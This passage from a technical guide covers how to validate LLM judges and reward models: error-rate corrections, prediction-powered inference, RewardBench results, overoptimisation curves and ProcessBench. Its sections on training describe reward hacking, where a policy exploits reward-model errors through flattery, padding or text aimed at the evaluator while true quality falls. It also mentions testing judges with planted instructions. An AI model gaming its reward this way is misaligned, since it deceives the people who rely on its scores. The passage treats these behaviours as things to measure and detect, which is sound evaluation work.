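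This assumes that the judge treats both systems alike. If it rejects only 70 percent of system B's bad answers (a specificity of 0.7), B's corrected rate falls to 50 percent. If it passes 75 percent of B's good answers and rejects 90 percent of the bad ones, B's corrected rate is 77 percent and B is the better system. The observed rates are the same in all these cases, so human labels for each system are needed to determine which case applies.

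In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found such a reversal in real data. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice biology questions with known answers. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether the reasoning was accurate and led to the correct option. The figures are percentages.

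| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6 | 71.8 | +4.8 |
| Judge's pass rate | 69.9 | 82.6 | −12.7 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates for both | 24.4 | 57.7 | −33.0 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | 57.5 | 57.7 | −0.2 |

The judge passed 99 percent of Qwen's correct answers but only 75 percent of Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with Qwen's error rates made the comparison worse than leaving them uncorrected. Using each model's own error rates removed most of the bias, but the 95 percent interval for the difference between the models ran from −64 to +53 points. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which was only 0.09 for Gemma, and dividing by such a small number magnifies errors.

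Part of the judge's apparent unfairness may come from the task. The prompt asked about the explanation, but an answer with the correct option counted as correct even when its explanation was thin. But von Däniken and colleagues also found that most trained translation metrics had different error rates for different systems.

Checking that the error rates look similar isn't enough either. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no significant difference between the two models in the judge's sensitivity plus specificity, and the models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points. Yet correcting with shared error rates put the less accurate model ahead by 8.9 points, a statistically significant gap.

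### The margin of error

A corrected rate is uncertain because the judge scored a limited number of outputs and because people labelled a limited number. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, build a confidence interval that includes both sources, using the approximate variance

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

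Here p is the observed pass rate over n outputs, q₁ is the sensitivity, estimated from m₁ good outputs, and q₀ is the specificity, estimated from m₀ bad ones.

System A now has 1,000 answers that only the judge has scored and 200 others, chosen at random, that people have also labelled. About 143 of the 200 will be good and 57 bad. The formula gives 71 percent, with a margin of 7.7 points either way. The usual margin for the raw 70 percent is only 2.8 points, because it ignores the judge's mistakes. Scoring a million more answers with the judge would reduce the formula's margin from 7.7 points to 6.6 at best.

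The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of 6.3 points. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does better than human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, even with unlimited judge scores. If both are 0.9, the true pass rate must also lie between 17 and 83 percent. They tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two anonymous answers. None met the condition there, but GPT-4.1 mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

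Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 labels make the interval narrower than 10 points, but 200 is a poor rule of thumb. The observed rate in their example is 30 percent and the specificity is 0.7, so the corrected rate is zero and the procedure cuts off the half of the interval below zero. With the same judge and an observed rate of 50 percent, their formula requires nearly 900 labels.

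### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the labels more efficiently and also works for graded scores. It averages the judge's scores over many outputs, then adds the average difference between human and judge on a small labelled sample:

estimate = mean judge score (N unlabelled outputs) + mean of (human − judge) (n labelled outputs)

Suppose the judge gives 10,000 translations an average of 78 points, and people score five others from the same system.

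| Translation | Human | Judge | Human − judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 74 | −4 |
| 2 | 85 | 95 | −10 |
| 3 | 60 | 74 | −14 |
| 4 | 90 | 88 | +2 |
| 5 | 75 | 79 | −4 |
| Mean | 76 | 82 | −6 |

The estimate is 78 − 6 = 72. The human average is higher, at 76, but the five translations were probably better than usual, since the judge gave them 82 points on average. If the labelled and unlabelled outputs are separate random samples, the variance is

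Var = Var(judge)/N + Var(human − judge)/n

With 10,000 judge scores, the first term is close to zero. The differences have a variance of 38, so the standard error is √(38/5), or 2.8 points. The human scores have a variance of 142.5, which would give a standard error of 5.3 points without the judge. Five labels are too few in practice.

If the judge is very noisy, the differences vary more than the human scores do, and plain PPI is worse than ignoring the judge. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight λ:

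estimate = mean human score + λ · (mean judge score, unlabelled − mean judge score, labelled)

In the example, λ = 1 gives 76 + (78 − 82) = 72 as before, and λ = 0 gives the human average of 76. The method picks the λ that minimises the variance of the estimate, and this λ is close to 0 for a noisy judge. With the best λ and very many judge scores, the variance is 1 − r² times that of the human average alone, where r is the correlation between human and judge scores. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that the number of human labels needed shrinks by about the same factor. A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the labels, and 0.9 saves about four fifths. Gao and colleagues use these savings to rank evaluators. The relevant correlation is within the outputs of the system we want to measure, since pooling several systems can inflate it.

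For system A, with the same 200 labels and 1,000 judge scores as before, the approximate margins are:

| Method | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.3 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 7.7 |
| PPI | 5.7 |
| Weighted PPI | 4.9 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples PPI always has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction, unless the judge is perfect.

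They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and between 41 and 49 labels per pair. Weighted PPI gave 90 percent intervals 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for the Rogan–Gladen correction. But by the textbook formula, the human labels alone would give an interval about 25 points wide, so adding the judges seems not to have helped. The judges had high error rates, and a small sample makes it hard to choose λ well. *No Free Lunch* (2025) challenges the claim that weighted PPI always does at least as well as labels alone, because weighted PPI depends on the small labelled sample however many judge scores there are.

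On Fiedler's biology questions, weighted PPI correctly ranked Gemma higher but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, when the true lead was 4.8. The interval, 5.9 to 23.7, did not include the true value. This result comes from a single random split into labelled and unlabelled questions, so an unlucky labelled sample may explain the error.

PPI needs a random sample of the system's own outputs. If the company instead labels a different collection, in which half the answers are good, a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8 passes 55 percent of them. PPI then subtracts the 5-point excess from system A's score, lowering it from 70 to 65 percent. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives the right figure, 71 percent, because it takes only the judge's error rates from the labeled data. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. It is better when the labels come from an older collection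 and there is good evidence that the error rates carry over.

### How many ratings a comparison needs

Even a large number of judge scores can't replace the labels. If longer answers win more often, they may be better or the judge may favour length, and its verdicts alone can't show which. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that when a statistical model separates the two without further evidence, the result depends on the model's assumptions. The paper proposes checking those assumptions with a few trusted labels, or having the judge compare different renderings of the same answer.

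Von Däniken and colleagues calculated how many ratings it takes to tell two systems apart. The table gives the smallest difference in pass rate, in percentage points, that would be statistically significant when the automatic evaluator is right 70 percent of the time.

| Human ratings | No automatic ratings | 1,000 automatic | 10,000 automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10.9 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 13.4 | 8.5 | 3.3 |
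| 1,000 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 2,500 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 5,000 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

To detect a difference of 2 points, a team needs about 5,000 human ratings, or 2,500 human and 10,000 automatic ones. The favorable figures in the top row hold only if the evaluator's error rates are known exactly, and measuring those rates also takes human labels.

The same paper tests this on English-to-German translations from WMT 2021, counting a translation as good if the raters found no error. With 527 human ratings per system, there was enough data to show that Huawei's system, with 58 percent good translations, was worse than two others with 64 and 67 percent. 100 human ratings and 1,000 from BLEURT weren't enough to separate any of the three. BLEU had a sensitivity and specificity of only about 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. Even a billion BLEU ratings would hardly have helped, because 527 segments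 were too few to estimate its error rates precisely.

For a release filter the calculation is simpler, because people can rate the segments it lets through. The translation company in the second section allows at most one serious error in 200 published segments. If raters find no serious error in a random sample of 600, the company can be 95 percent confident that it meets this target. If they find one, the company needs a sample of about 950 for the same confidence.

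### The limit on savings

A better judge saves more labels, but the saving is limited when the evaluated model is at least as accurate as the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, for pass/fail verdicts, no unbiased method has a lower variance than weighted PPI with the best λ, so the share of labels saved can't exceed r². They also proved that r² is at most 0.5 if the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is. In that case, the judge can save at most half of the labels.

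If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, a judge that passes every answer is right 90 percent of the time. The theorem applies to judges that are no more accurate than that. The table compares three judges that each give 10 wrong verdicts on these 100 answers.

| Judge | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|
| Passes all 100 answers | 0% |
| Misses 5 of the 10 bad answers and rejects 5 good ones | 20% |
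| Catches all 10 bad answers and rejects 10 good ones | 44% |

All three agree with people 90 percent of the time, so the agreement rate is a poor guide to the savings. It is also a poor guide to bias. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85 percent agreement can score one model 15 points too high and another 15 points too low.

The theorem assumes that the labelled outputs are a random sample and that the method uses only the verdicts, not the content of the questions. Sampling easy and hard questions separately might save slightly more labels. The accuracy condition also fails when judging is easier than answering, for example because the judge has a verified reference. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on savings rises from half of the labels to three quarters.

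In tests on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the possible saving stayed below half unless a leading model judged a much weaker one, and on MMLU it was often far below half. The judges were from 2024, but the limit depends on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates, so it will apply to any new model at least as good as the best available judge.

### What a validation report must contain

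Fiedler recommends reporting whether and how the results were corrected, the error rates for each system with confidence intervals, and which sources of random variation those intervals include. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) adds that researchers should state whether the model judged other models' outputs, annotated other text, or did both. The table shows an invented report on systems A and B, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

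| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Choose between A and B; an answer passes if it is correct and complete |
| Evaluator | Model name and dated version, full prompt and settings; no reference answer |
| Human labels | 200 answers per system, drawn at random; two support specialists each, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Judge scores | 1,000 further answers per system |
| Sensitivity | A 0.90 (0.84–0.94), B 0.90 (0.83–0.94) |
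| Specificity | A 0.81 (0.69–0.89), B 0.70 (0.60–0.78) |
| Raw pass rate | A 70%, B 60% |
| Corrected pass rate, weighted PPI | A 71.5% (67–76), B 50% (44–56) |
| Difference | 21.5 points (14–29) |
| Intervals include | Chance in the choice of answers, but not errors by the specialists |
| Shortcut tests | Results with the question removed, with padded answers and with planted instructions |
| Not tested | Languages other than English |

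If the error rates are high or differ a lot between systems, the report should make a weaker claim, such as "the data don't show which system is better". Trying several corrections and publishing the most favourable one would introduce a new bias into the scores.

A validation result also expires when its conditions change. How much new work this causes depends on what has changed.

| Change | What to do |
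|---|---|
| New judge, model version or prompt | Run it on the outputs that people have already labelled |
| New system to evaluate | Label a random sample of its outputs |
| New subject area or language | Label new outputs from every system |
| New definition of a pass | Have people label the old outputs again |
| No known change | Rescore old outputs regularly and label a few new ones |

Replacing the judge takes little work because the old labels remain valid. But if developers keep adjusting the prompt until the judge does well on those labels, its measured error rates will be lower than its true ones. They should set some labels aside and use them only for the final test.

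## Validating reward models that will be used for training

The corrections in the previous section assume that people have labelled a random sample of the outputs that the evaluator scores. Training breaks this assumption because every update moves the model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly, including some whose high scores are wrong. A reward model that is accurate on a model's current outputs can therefore be inaccurate on the outputs the model produces after training.

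A short calculation shows how strong this effect can be. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model usually learns to maximise

expected reward − λ · KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting point, and λ sets the penalty for moving. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(reward/λ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one answer in 1,000 ends with a compliment to the user, and the reward model wrongly gives these answers 1 point more than all the others. With λ = 0.1, their weight grows by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, and 96 percent of the trained model's answers end with a compliment. Before training, a random sample of 2,000 answers would contain about two of them, too few to noticeably affect measured accuracy.

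Real training runs move toward the ideal solution but don't reach it. The most reliable test of a reward model is to train a model with it and have people judge that model's outputs. Because this is slow and expensive, most developers start with a benchmark.

### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and it measures how often the reward model scores the better response higher. Random guessing would get 50 percent on average. The four categories are chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning (Frick, Li et al., 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*). Many of the prompts came from existing tests of chat models.

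*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. Most of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users. Outside the Ties category, each prompt comes with one good response and three bad ones, and the reward model must score the good one above all three, so guessing gets 25 percent. A model that orders 90 percent of pairs correctly, with independent errors, passes only 0.9³, or 73 percent, of these items. The new format may therefore explain much of the roughly 20-point drop in scores from the old benchmark to the new one.

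The table gives results for Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, which came first in the paper, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro as a prompted judge, which came fifth. Both date from 2025.

| Category | Prompts | The good response | Skywork | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | contains no factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
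| Mathematics | 183 | is correct | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | refuses or complies as it should | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | answers the question that the user asked | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | is one of several correct answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The average gives each category the same weight, so the 102 prompts in Ties count as much as the 495 in Focus. Anyone training a model on mathematics would do better to look at that row, where the overall winner trails by 12 points.

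Ties also tests the size of the score differences. Suppose the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, and a reward model gives "red" 2.0, "green" 1.0 and "brown" 0.5. Both correct answers outscore the incorrect one, but a model trained on these scores would gain more by switching from green to red than from brown to green, so it would learn to always say red. Part of the Ties score therefore depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored correct answers.

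### Whether benchmark scores predict training results

Frick and colleagues tested this with nine of the popular, high-scoring reward models on RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the response that a reward model scored highest became the chosen response, and one at a random rank became the rejected response. They then trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones. Chatbot Arena users compared the trained models' responses without knowing which model wrote which, and cast 12,190 votes.

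The best of the nine trained models scored 1216 on the Arena's rating scale and the original Llama scored 1178, so users would prefer the trained model about 55 percent of the time. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. The model trained with Nemotron-4, a reward model with 340 billion parameters, came last. Among these nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse training results. But all nine did well on RewardBench, so the benchmark may still separate good reward models from terrible ones.

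The same researchers built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). It contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena and 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, which a program can check for correctness. Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of the training results. The correlation was higher, peaking at 0.80, when the researchers scored each reward model by a figure close to its accuracy in its worst category of prompt, such as coding or mathematics, instead of its average across categories.

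A plausible reason for this is that a reward model with a higher average can still fail in one category. Suppose one reward model is right 70 percent of the time in all six categories, while another is right 78 percent of the time in five and 50 percent in coding. The second has the higher average, but a model in training can learn nothing useful about code from it and may learn to exploit its errors.

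The evidence for the worst-case rule is weak, though. With nine reward models, the 95 percent confidence interval around a correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.29 to 0.96, and 0.80 was the highest correlation among the many combinations the researchers tried. Their data also contain a counterexample. InternLM2-7B picked the correct program in only 44 percent of coding pairs, worse than guessing, yet the model trained with it came third in the vote.

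Malik and colleagues ran larger experiments on RewardBench 2. To test best-of-N selection, they had Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models picked one answer per prompt. The average quality of a reward model's picks had a correlation of 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score. The models covered a wide range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get, so this doesn't show that the benchmark can separate two good reward models.

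Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models for training with PPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the reward model scores new answers as the model being trained writes them. RewardBench 2 identified the worst reward models, but among those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5, a higher score brought hardly any improvement. Some reward models near the top did badly, apparently because they came from a different line of models than the one being trained. For example, a reward model built on Llama Instruct worked poorly for training Tulu, although both descend from the same base model. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

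They also report the best checkpoint from each set of PPO runs. This is reasonable if a developer can recognise the best checkpoint, but it hides any decline later in training. Two reward models may look equally good even if the performance of a policy trained with one of them collapses soon after its best checkpoint.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, avoided the cost of human votes by letting one reward model stand in for the truth. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, with a different share of the labels flipped at random for each. Every model in turn served as the standard for the other nine, which gives 90 combinations. For each, they measured how much of the possible improvement survived:

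share of improvement = (true score after training on the proxy − starting score) / (true score after training on the standard − starting score)

If the true score starts at 2, reaches 6 after training on the standard and reaches 5 after training on the proxy, the proxy achieves 75% of the standard's gain. The rank correlation between this share and the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results. Results may be harder to predict for real reward models, because random label flips don't create the systematic weaknesses that a model in training can exploit.

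Wen and colleagues also report results that are useful for designing a test set. For PPO, accuracy predicted the outcome better when the test compared very good answers with average ones, while for best-of-N, comparing average answers with bad ones helped. This makes sense if PPO improves the model more, so that the reward model must later distinguish between good answers. For a fixed total number of responses, having more responses per prompt was generally more useful than having more prompts. Taking the test responses from the model that would later be trained didn't consistently help.

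Work from 2026 has not produced a reliable predictor either. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. Its published correlations are all multiples of 1/35, which suggests the comparison covered only six reward models. With six models, even a correlation of 0.8 could be due to chance.

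*R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. On one benchmark, HelpSteer3, verdict accuracy correlated at only 0.37 with training results, while a score that also counted the quality of the reasons reached 0.95. The accuracies all lay between 73 and 76 percent, which leaves little variation to correlate with training results. Still, checking the reasons could expose a reward model that reaches the right verdict by a shortcut.

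### Why a more accurate reward model can teach worse

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on the gaps between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that even when a reward model orders every pair correctly, the language model trained on it can improve very slowly. Suppose a language model writes three kinds of answer to a prompt equally often and almost never writes gibberish.

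| Answer | Share of outputs | Reward model S | Reward model T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Good | 1/3 | 0.99 | −0.5 |
| Mediocre | 1/3 | 0.98 | 0.0 |
| Gibberish | almost 0 | −1.00 | −1.0 |

S orders all six pairs correctly. T has one pair wrong, because it prefers the mediocre answer to the good one. In a simple model of training, the logit of an answer (the number that the model converts into a probability) grows at the rate

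probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward)

For the excellent answer, the rate is 1/3 × 0.01, or 0.003, with S and 1/3 × 0.83, or 0.28, with T. So T, the less accurate reward model, moves the language model towards the excellent answer about 80 times as fast. Multiplying all of S's scores by a constant wouldn't solve the problem if rewards have to stay between −1 and 1, since S already uses the whole range, nearly all of it for a distinction that isn't useful for training this language model.

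Razin and colleagues measure the problem by the variance of the rewards for the language model's own answers. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3. In the example, T's variance is about 5,800 times S's, so the minimum time is 18 times as long with S. For a weaker language model that often writes gibberish, S's rewards would have a high variance, and S might be the better choice. The best reward model therefore depends on the language model being trained, which a fixed leaderboard can't take into account.

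In theory, training on a reward model can lead to the best answer even if the model ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. For example, a model that puts the best of 100 possible answers first but reverses the order of the other 99 gets only 99 of 4,950 pairs right, or 2 percent. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a proxy with higher variance could even produce better results than training on the true reward.

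*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) extends this work by sorting reward errors by their effect. An error on an answer that the model almost never writes makes little difference at first, and so does scoring a bad answer slightly too high. Some errors help. Suppose 1 percent of a model's answers are excellent and deserve a reward of 1, 40 percent are mediocre and deserve 0.6, and 59 percent are bad and deserve 0. The average reward is 0.25. By the formula above, the logit of the mediocre answer grows at a rate of 0.14 and that of the excellent answer at only 0.0075, so the model shifts towards mediocre answers and may keep producing them for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, only the excellent answer's logit grows.

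Shang and colleagues used these ideas to design versions of accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors. These usually predicted RLHF results better than ordinary accuracy across several families of language model, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

Both theories rely on simplified language models and exact calculations of each training step. They show that accuracy alone can't be sufficient, but they don't give a safe threshold for variance. High variance isn't good in itself, since a reward model that assigned large random scores would also have it.

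### Overoptimisation

The classic study of training too hard on a reward model is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They used a large reward model as the truth, trained smaller proxies on its verdicts, and tracked the true score as a language model improved on the proxy's score. It rose, peaked and then fell. With d as the square root of KL, their fitted curves were

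true gain with best-of-N = d · (α − β · d)

true gain with reinforcement learning = d · (α − β · log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-N, KL is log N − (N − 1)/N. If α = 2 and β = 0.5, the true gain is 1.8 for the best of 16 answers, peaks at 2.0 for the best of about 150, and falls back to 1.6 for the best of 10,000, even though the proxy's score keeps rising.

Wen and colleagues looked at how much of this accuracy can predict. In the simplest case, the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Selecting high scores then also selects lucky noise, so only part of the apparent gain is real. They solved the relationship between accuracy and the real part numerically, but it also has a closed form:

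real share of the gain = sin²(180° × (accuracy − 0.5))

| Accuracy on random pairs | Real share of the gain |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 67% | 25% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% |

Under these assumptions the true score never falls, but it grows more slowly than the reward. In the experiments, however, some proxies caused a clear decline, while others with similar accuracy caused hardly any. A decline requires errors that get worse as scores rise, such as a preference for length that is harmless among answers of ordinary length but absurd among very long ones. The decline can start early. On short programming tasks, Frick and colleagues found that many reward models picked worse programs as the number of candidates grew towards 32.

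The comparison by Lavie and colleagues in the second section provides evidence from outside the laboratory. They made it with and without the translation systems that developers had probably tuned on metrics. The table shows how well a wider range of evaluators agree with people at the system level.

| Evaluator | Underlying model | All systems | Without probably tuned systems |
|---|---|---|---|
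| COMET-22 | XLM-RoBERTa | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| Translation-only sentinel | XLM-RoBERTa | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| MetricX-25 | Gemma 3 12B | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| CometKiwi | InfoXLM | 0.526 | 0.551 |
| BLEU | None | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| Command R7B | Command R7B | 0.568 | 0.478 |

BLEU looks clearly better than COMET-22 when all systems are included, but the two are level when the tuned systems are excluded. Tuning also seems to make metrics related to COMET-22 less reliable, which is a reason not to check a model trained on one metric with another from the same family.

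Removing systems also changes the test, and the effect can be large. Command R7B, a small LLM judge that probably nobody had tuned against, lost 0.090, more than COMET-22 gained. The evidence that tuning is the cause comes from the pattern across evaluators. Most trained metrics improved, while string metrics and the strongest LLM judges stayed where they were.

### Same-prompt comparisons and calibration

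Gehrmann offers another explanation for the weak link between benchmarks and training. He argues that reward benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 resemble system-level tests because they report how often an evaluator identifies the best output, and that they should report segment-level results instead. This description doesn't quite fit WMT's definitions. Under those, RewardBench 2 is a segment-level test grouped by item, because it compares responses to the same prompt and never averages a system's scores.

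PPE includes a system-level test, in which the reward model ranks the 20 chat models that wrote the responses. The rank correlations from this test had almost no relation to the training results, while accuracy on single pairs of responses had the strongest relation. Gehrmann is therefore right that reward models used for training need segment-level evaluation, though the main benchmarks already provide it.

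He also asks for tests of calibration, which check whether a reward model is as certain as it should be. Under the Bradley-Terry formula from the first section, a gap of 2.2 points between the scores of two responses means the model is 90 percent certain that people prefer the higher-scoring one. If people agree with it on only 75 percent of such pairs, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. The expected calibration error averages the difference between certainty and agreement over all levels of certainty.

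A reward model's calibration error doesn't seem to predict the results of best-of-N or PPO well. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, its rank correlation with the outcome was 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 for accuracy on the same data. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that the best-calibrated models on RewardBench 2 also tend to be accurate, but the relationship is imperfect.

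The weak result for best-of-N makes sense, because doubling all of a reward model's scores changes every level of certainty but none of the choices. The DPO runs by Frick and colleagues also used only the order of the scores. PPO does use their size, so it matters whether a point means the same on every prompt. If a reward model's scores span 10 points on cooking questions and 0.1 points on legal ones, the cooking questions will dominate training.

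Pairwise Difference Pearson would detect this, because it puts the score differences from all prompts on one scale. We don't yet know whether it predicts training results better than accuracy does. Wen and colleagues tried an ordinary Pearson correlation over five responses per prompt, and it did about as well as accuracy.

A reward model's scores can also grow too large during training. *ReMedy* (Tan and Monz, 2025) trained a translation metric like a reward model, on pairs of translations in which people had rated one higher than the other. With the usual training objective, its scores grew until they averaged 17. Adding a penalty for scores outside −3 to 3 brought the average down to 1.3. It also raised system-level accuracy from 79.6 to 90.9 percent and segment-level accuracy from 52.2 to 54.9 percent. Checking the distribution of scores is easy, so developers should do it first.

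### A validation sequence

No benchmark score can replace a training run, and the theorem by Skalse and colleagues rules out a general guarantee. But tests that take little compute can eliminate most bad candidates before training. Suppose a company wants to train a customer-service model and has five reward models to choose from.

1. The company uses RewardBench 2 or a similar benchmark only to discard weak candidates. It checks the categories closest to its own task, and prefers reward models built on the same line of models as the one it will train.
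2. The model to be trained writes eight answers to each of 300 real customer questions, and people rank them. The company calculates each candidate's accuracy within questions, separately for every type of question, and pays special attention to the worst type and to pairs of good answers.
3. On the same answers, it checks how far each candidate spreads its scores within a question, after putting all candidates on a common scale. A candidate that gives nearly equal scores to answers that people rank far apart will teach slowly.
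4. It has each candidate pick the best of 4, 16 and 64 answers, and people rate the picks. If quality falls as the number of answers grows, the candidate has a weakness that training would probably exploit. People also read the highest-scoring answers and look for padding, flattery and text aimed at the evaluator.
5. It trains a small model with each of the two best candidates, keeping the data and settings the same, and has an independent evaluator and people judge the results.

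The evaluator in the last step should come from a different family than the reward model and should have played no part in choosing the training data. In a small experiment of this kind, Tan and Monz trained the translation model ALMA-13B twice, once on preferences from their metric ReMedy and once on preferences from XCOMET, and scored both versions with five metrics. The version trained with ReMedy scored higher on all five, even on XCOMET, where it led by 90.3 to 90.2 on the 2022 test set.

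Using several metrics reduces the risk that the winner has only learned to score well on its own reward model. But four of the five metrics were trained on human ratings collected at WMT, so they may share weaknesses, and no human rated the translations. The winner led by only 1.2 to 1.4 BLEU points and 0.3 COMET-22 points (on a scale of 100). Lavie and colleagues estimate that it takes a gap of 3.0 points on BLEU or 1.7 on COMET-22 to be 80 percent confident that human ratings would differ significantly.

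The customer-service company should also save checkpoints during its small run. The table shows invented results for one reward model. Each win rate is the percentage of comparisons with the original model that the checkpoint won, and the last column gives the reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers from that checkpoint.

| Training steps | Average reward | Wins, independent judge | Wins, people | Reward model's accuracy |
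|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | – | – | 74 |
| 500 | 0.9 | 58 | 57 | 72 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 63 | 61 | 67 |
| 2,000 | 2.3 | 59 | 54 | 56 |

After 1,000 steps, the reward keeps rising but people like the answers less, and the reward model does little better than guessing on the new answers. With 1,000 human comparisons per checkpoint, the margin of error is about 3 points, so the fall in win rate from 61% to 54% is unlikely to be chance. The company should keep the checkpoint at 1,000 steps and confirm its win rate on new questions, since picking the best of several checkpoints tends to overstate how good it is. If the company wants to train further, it should first have people label answers from that checkpoint and update the reward model with those labels.

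## How ProcessBench tests evaluators of mathematical reasoning

Experts can usually agree on whether a step in a mathematical solution is right, so a company that trains a model on mathematics can set a more exact test than the customer-service company in the previous section, which had to ask people which answers they preferred. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests the validity of evaluators on 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, in which experts marked the first wrong step, if there was one. An evaluator gets an item right if it identifies the same step, or returns −1 when the solution has no error.

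### One item

One problem is to find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The table shows a shortened version of a solution by Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small language model. Step numbers start at 0.

| Step | Content | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cosine repeats every 360°. | Correct |
| 1 | 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°. | Correct |
| 2 | Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and cos 208° = cos(−28°). | First error |
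| 3 | Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°. | Not judged |

The correct response is 2. The identity in that step should be cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ, but the minus sign is missing. This error would lead to an answer of 28 instead of 152. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, caught the mistake by trying θ = 30°. The identity as written would make cos 150° equal to cos 30°, but the first is negative and the second is positive.

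Step 3 shows why only the first error counts. The step is sound in itself, because cosine is an even function, but it starts from a wrong value. Annotators could reasonably disagree about whether to call it correct, and stopping at the first error avoids that disagreement.

An error needn't be a false statement. Annotators also mark invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing conditions or justifications.

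### From problems to labels

The problems come from four public test sets. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, while MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH contain competition problems up to Olympiad level. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Some solutions had a paragraph break after every line and others put several deductions in one paragraph, so Zheng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct divide the text into steps of similar size without changing the wording. It changed the wording in fewer than 0.5 percent of cases, and they removed any solution whose final answer had changed.

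The researchers then balanced the collection, with 200 right and 200 wrong final answers for GSM8K and 500 of each for the other three sources. The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had passed an exam for the job, but they hesitated over Olympiad problems they weren't sure how to solve, so the researchers gave them reference solutions.

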